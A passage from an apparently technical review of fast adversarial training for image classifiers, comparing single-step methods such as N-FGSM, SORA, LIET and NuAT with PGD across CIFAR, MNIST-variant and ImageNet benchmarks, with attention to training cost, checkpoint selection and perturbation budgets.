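The penalty contains gradients, so the parameter update needs the gradient of a gradient. This calculation, called double backpropagation, makes training much slower. Andriushchenko and Flammarion hoped that later researchers would find a penalty that has the same effect without double backpropagation.

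NuAT (2021) penalises changes in the network's outputs. For each batch, it forms a matrix with one row per image, holding the difference between the network's scores on the perturbed and clean versions. It adds λ times the nuclear norm of this matrix (the sum of its singular values) to the clean loss. TRADES also penalises changes in the output, but it treats each image separately and takes several steps to search for the perturbation.

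You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and replace the loss at the perturbation it returns. Let f be the network's list of scores on the clean image and f′ the list on the perturbed one. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, and its curvature never exceeds ½, so

$$L(f') \;\le\; L(f) + (f'-f)\cdot\nabla_f L(f) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|f'-f\|_2^2$$

They train on the right-hand side. The gradient ∇_f L is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct label's entry, so computing it needs no backward pass.

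Suppose the correct class has a score of 2 and the only other class has a score of 0. If the attack swaps the scores, the loss on the perturbed input is 2.13 and the bound is 2.60. If the attack instead lowers both scores by 2, the predicted probabilities stay the same and the loss remains 0.13, but the bound is 2.13. Training on the bound therefore discourages even harmless changes in the scores.

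Unlike the bounds in certified training, this one applies only to the perturbation that the attack found. It doesn't limit the loss elsewhere in the box, so it can't make up for an attack that misses the harmful perturbations. You and Lee's results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fit this limitation:

| Attack in training | AutoAttack accuracy, usual loss | AutoAttack accuracy, upper bound | Training time, usual loss | Training time, upper bound |
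|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 43.3% | 38.5% | 0.86 h | 1.16 h |
| N-FGSM | 45.2% | 47.0% | 0.58 h | 0.70 h |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 45.8% | 47.3% | 3.02 h | 3.27 h |
| FGSM-PGI | 48.4% | 48.4% | 0.89 h | 1.19 h |
| PGD, 10 steps | 48.3% | 49.9% | 2.34 h | 2.64 h |

The bound made random-start FGSM worse, which You and Lee attribute to that method's misleading perturbations. The bound helped N-FGSM and PGD by almost the same amount. FGSM-PGI matched PGD with the usual loss but fell 1.5 points behind when both used the bound. A new loss can therefore make a single-step method look as good as PGD when nobody has tried that loss with PGD.

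### A step size from the second gradient

FGSM fails when a full step carries the image past the nearby peak in the loss. SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates how far the attack should go from the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, p its sign, and H the matrix of second derivatives. Along the direction p, a quadratic approximation gives

$$L(x+\alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, p^{\top} H p$$

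If the curvature p⊤Hp is negative, the maximum is at α* = −‖g‖₁ / p⊤Hp. Computing H would take far too long, but the gradient g′ at the end of a trial step α reveals how much the slope has changed. This gives

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-v}, \qquad v = \frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

The ratio v is 1 if the slope hasn't changed, and negative if the step has gone past the peak. On the earlier sine curve, FGSM's full step of 1 changed the slope from 3 to −2.97, so v = −0.99 and the formula gives a step of 0.50. The true peak is at 0.52.

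SORA obtains g′ with little extra computation by extending the backward pass of the parameter update to the input pixels. That pass already uses the current batch's perturbation, so SORA averages the new estimate with earlier ones and applies the result to the next batch. It replaces the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps α* at 2ε. It then draws a separate step size between 0 and α* for every pixel and colour channel.

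The angle between g and g′ can serve as a warning of collapse. In one FGSM run, its cosine began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. GradAlign's cosine fell at the same time, but computing it takes an extra backward pass.

On CIFAR-10, the curvature estimate hardly matters, because SORA used its maximum step for nearly the whole run. At a budget of 8/255, the constant and the cap imply that it takes this step whenever v is above about 0.68. SORA is then a random-start attack with random step lengths and no clipping to the box. Its AutoAttack accuracy on a PreActResNet-18, a close variant of the ResNet-18, was therefore similar to that of N-FGSM, at 43.8% compared with 44.0%.

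SORA does much better on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 35.5%, while N-FGSM, GradAlign and random-start FGSM all scored below 2%. But Teymourian and colleagues had used this dataset to choose SORA's settings, and the settings matter. Raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 19.9%. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its PathMNIST accuracy under the same attack from 18.8% to 37.1%, but lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%.

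TissueMNIST, a dataset of kidney cell images, provides a fairer test because nobody tuned SORA on it. At a budget of 3/255, SORA scored 47.1% and N-FGSM 48.2%. SORA didn't collapse in any of the published tests, which is an advantage, but it wasn't always the most robust single-step method.

### Where the time goes

Wong and colleagues became known for training a robust CIFAR-10 network in six minutes. On the same hardware, Mądry and colleagues' original code took 83 hours. Most of this difference has nothing to do with the attack. Wong and colleagues used a smaller network, a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, and arithmetic with fewer digits. They also applied these changes to the other methods and measured how long each took to reach 45% accuracy under PGD:

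| Training | Epochs | Forward-backward pairs per batch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 15 | 2 | 6.3 min |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 1 | 17.4 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 10 | 8 | 17.5 min |

The epochs for free training count every repeat of a batch. Multiplying epochs by pairs gives 30, 80 and 80, and the training times are almost exactly proportional to these products. The number of passes therefore predicts training time well when all methods share the same code. The single-step attack made training 2.8 times as fast, and the other changes account for the rest of the speedup.

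The 45% threshold also favoured FGSM. In longer runs with the same techniques, seven-step PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while random-start FGSM reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. FGSM training matched the PGD result published in 2017 (45.8%) but not Wong and colleagues' own improved version of PGD, although they called it as effective as PGD training.

PGD and random-start FGSM gave much closer results on MNIST. Wong and colleagues trained a small network with each method, using perturbations of up to 0.3. An exact solver then proved that the PGD network was robust to every perturbation of up to 0.1 on 96.7% of the test images, and the FGSM network on 96.8%.

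Training times from different programs are harder to compare. In You and Lee's experiments, N-FGSM took 0.58 hours and random-start FGSM took 0.86, although both compute two gradients per batch. N-FGSM also took about as long as ordinary training, which computes only one.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao published their benchmark in April 2026 to remove such differences. They reimplemented more than twenty methods in one program and trained each for 100 epochs with three random seeds, using the same optimiser, the same network for each dataset and no additional images. The table shows the mean results on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, with the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy across seeds. LIET, a single-step method, removes label information from the attack to prevent collapse.

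| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 1,996 s |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 1,902 s |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% ± 0.2 | 1,979 s |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 1,941 s |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 5,612 s |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.9% ± 0.1 | 2,647 s |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 2,605 s |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 2,937 s |
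| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% ± 0.1 | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 7,027 s |

N-FGSM has the best trade-off between training time and robustness in this table. It takes no longer than plain FGSM and scores over 10 points higher. GradAlign takes nearly three times as long for a gain of 0.2 points, which is well within the variation between seeds.

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or even surpass PGD. On CIFAR-10, six single-step methods in the table match or beat PGD trained without weight averaging, five of them by more than 3 points, but none beats PGD trained with it. PGD with averaging is the right comparison, because Pan and Yao list averaging among the techniques they applied to every method. Plain PGD appears to be the exception, so the single-step methods' lead over it mostly reflects the effect of averaging.

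The plain PGD result is also low for this type of network. You and Lee's PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored 48.3%, 4 points higher, after the same number of epochs but with a different learning-rate schedule.

Results on the other two datasets are similar, except that NuAT fails:

| Training | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack | Time on Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 21.4% | 16.3% | 8,129 s |
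| N-FGSM | 24.9% | 18.8% | 8,163 s |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 25.4% | 17.9% | 35,944 s |
| FGSM-PGI | 26.3% | 19.6% | 11,200 s |
| LIET | 26.6% | 19.9% | 11,463 s |
| NuAT | 14.4% | 10.2% | 15,309 s |
| PGD | 21.4% | 17.0% | 28,575 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 26.9% | 19.8% | 28,573 s |

LIET comes within half a point of averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and is 0.1 points ahead on Tiny ImageNet, which is less than the variation between seeds. It takes between a third and two fifths as long as PGD. On this evidence, the best single-step methods match PGD in robust accuracy but don't clearly surpass it. Pan's later method with resets scored slightly higher on two of these datasets, but its loss included penalties that the PGD runs lacked.

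The match comes with lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, LIET classified 50.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 57.6% for averaged PGD. FGSM-PGI came closer, at 56.6%, but on Tiny ImageNet it used 18.6 GB of memory, four times as much as plain FGSM. Pan also helped to develop LIET, and researchers tend to know the best settings for their own methods. This may favour LIET in the comparison, but it is no reason to distrust the numbers, since the code is public.

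NuAT may fail on the harder datasets partly because of its settings. Teymourian and colleagues found that its training breaks down on datasets with many classes at the usual penalty weight of 4. With a weight of 1, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a PreActResNet-18 reached 22.1%, close to the 22.9% of ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 45.9% with the same network, but with the very similar ResNet-18 it averaged only 18.6%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. NuAT is so sensitive to small choices that users may have to train several networks to find one that works, in which case it saves little time.

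Teymourian and colleagues trained without averaging, so it doesn't favour either PGD or the single-step methods in their tests. They ran ten-step PGD on 15 combinations of dataset and network, and in all 15 it had a higher AutoAttack accuracy than every single-step method. The lead ranged from 0.2 points on TissueMNIST to 18 on PathMNIST. But more steps don't always help. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, two-step PGD scored 42.3%, less than N-FGSM, though it was more accurate on clean images.

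### What the choice of checkpoint hides

The most surprising result in the FastAT Benchmark is plain FGSM's score of 37.3%, because plain FGSM scored 0.0% under AutoAttack on all four convolutional networks that Teymourian and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

This is probably because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. If a run collapses after 20 epochs, they report the network from before the collapse. FGSM's clean accuracy of 69.2% fits this, because Wong and colleagues got a similar 71.1% when they stopped FGSM training early. But the training time of 1,996 seconds is close to the times of the stable single-step methods, so it presumably covers all 100 epochs, most of which would have been wasted.

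Keeping the best checkpoint is reasonable in practice and takes little extra computation. Running ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images once per epoch adds about a tenth to the forward-backward passes of single-step training. But the resulting scores don't measure whether a method prevents collapse, and they don't distinguish a method that could have improved with a longer run from one that had already failed.

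Choosing a network by its PGD accuracy can also be misleading. ELLE is a single-step method that penalises departures from a linear loss. Its three CIFAR-10 runs averaged 50.7% under ten-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so all three looked robust. Under AutoAttack they averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Those figures would be consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. In that case, the selection procedure chose a network whose gradients caused PGD to overestimate its robustness.

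### Larger budgets and larger images

The benchmark tests one budget on images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, which are favourable conditions for single-step attacks. Teymourian and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with four budgets and tested each under ten-step PGD with the budget used in training:

| Training | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGrad | 66.5% | 43.3% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
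| N-FGSM | 66.4% | 48.7% | 37.5% | 29.2% |
| SORA | 66.9% | 48.6% | 37.3% | 27.1% |

MultiGrad computes gradients from several random starts and changes only the pixels on which their signs agree. MultiGrad, N-FGSM and SORA perform almost equally at 4/255, but MultiGrad's robustness collapses at 16/255, which a comparison at 4/255 alone would have missed. N-FGSM and SORA remain robust, though N-FGSM's clean accuracy falls from 87.4% at the smallest budget to 61.2% at the largest. The comparison includes no PGD-trained networks, so it doesn't show how much training with a multi-step attack would help as the budget grows.

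There is little evidence on full-sized photographs. Teymourian and colleagues trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.6% for SORA, 15.5% for N-FGSM and 0.0% for plain FGSM. Each figure comes from a single run, and the comparison again included no multi-step method.

On the whole of ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with random-start FGSM and compared it with free training. They tested both with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

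| Training and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start, 2/255 | 60.9% | 43.4% |
| Free, m = 4, 2/255 | 64.4% | 43.3% |
| FGSM, random start, 4/255 | 55.5% | 30.2% |
| Free, m = 4, 4/255 | 60.4% | 31.1% |

FGSM training took 12 hours on four graphics cards with reduced-precision arithmetic. Free training took 39 hours with the same arithmetic and 52 without it. Part of FGSM's speed advantage came from training on smaller versions of the images at first, which lowered performance when Wong and colleagues combined it with free training. FGSM was about as robust as free training, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 points lower. These results predate AutoAttack, and both methods approximate the inner maximisation with full-sized steps of about ε, so the results don't show how either method would compare with multi-step PGD on ImageNet.
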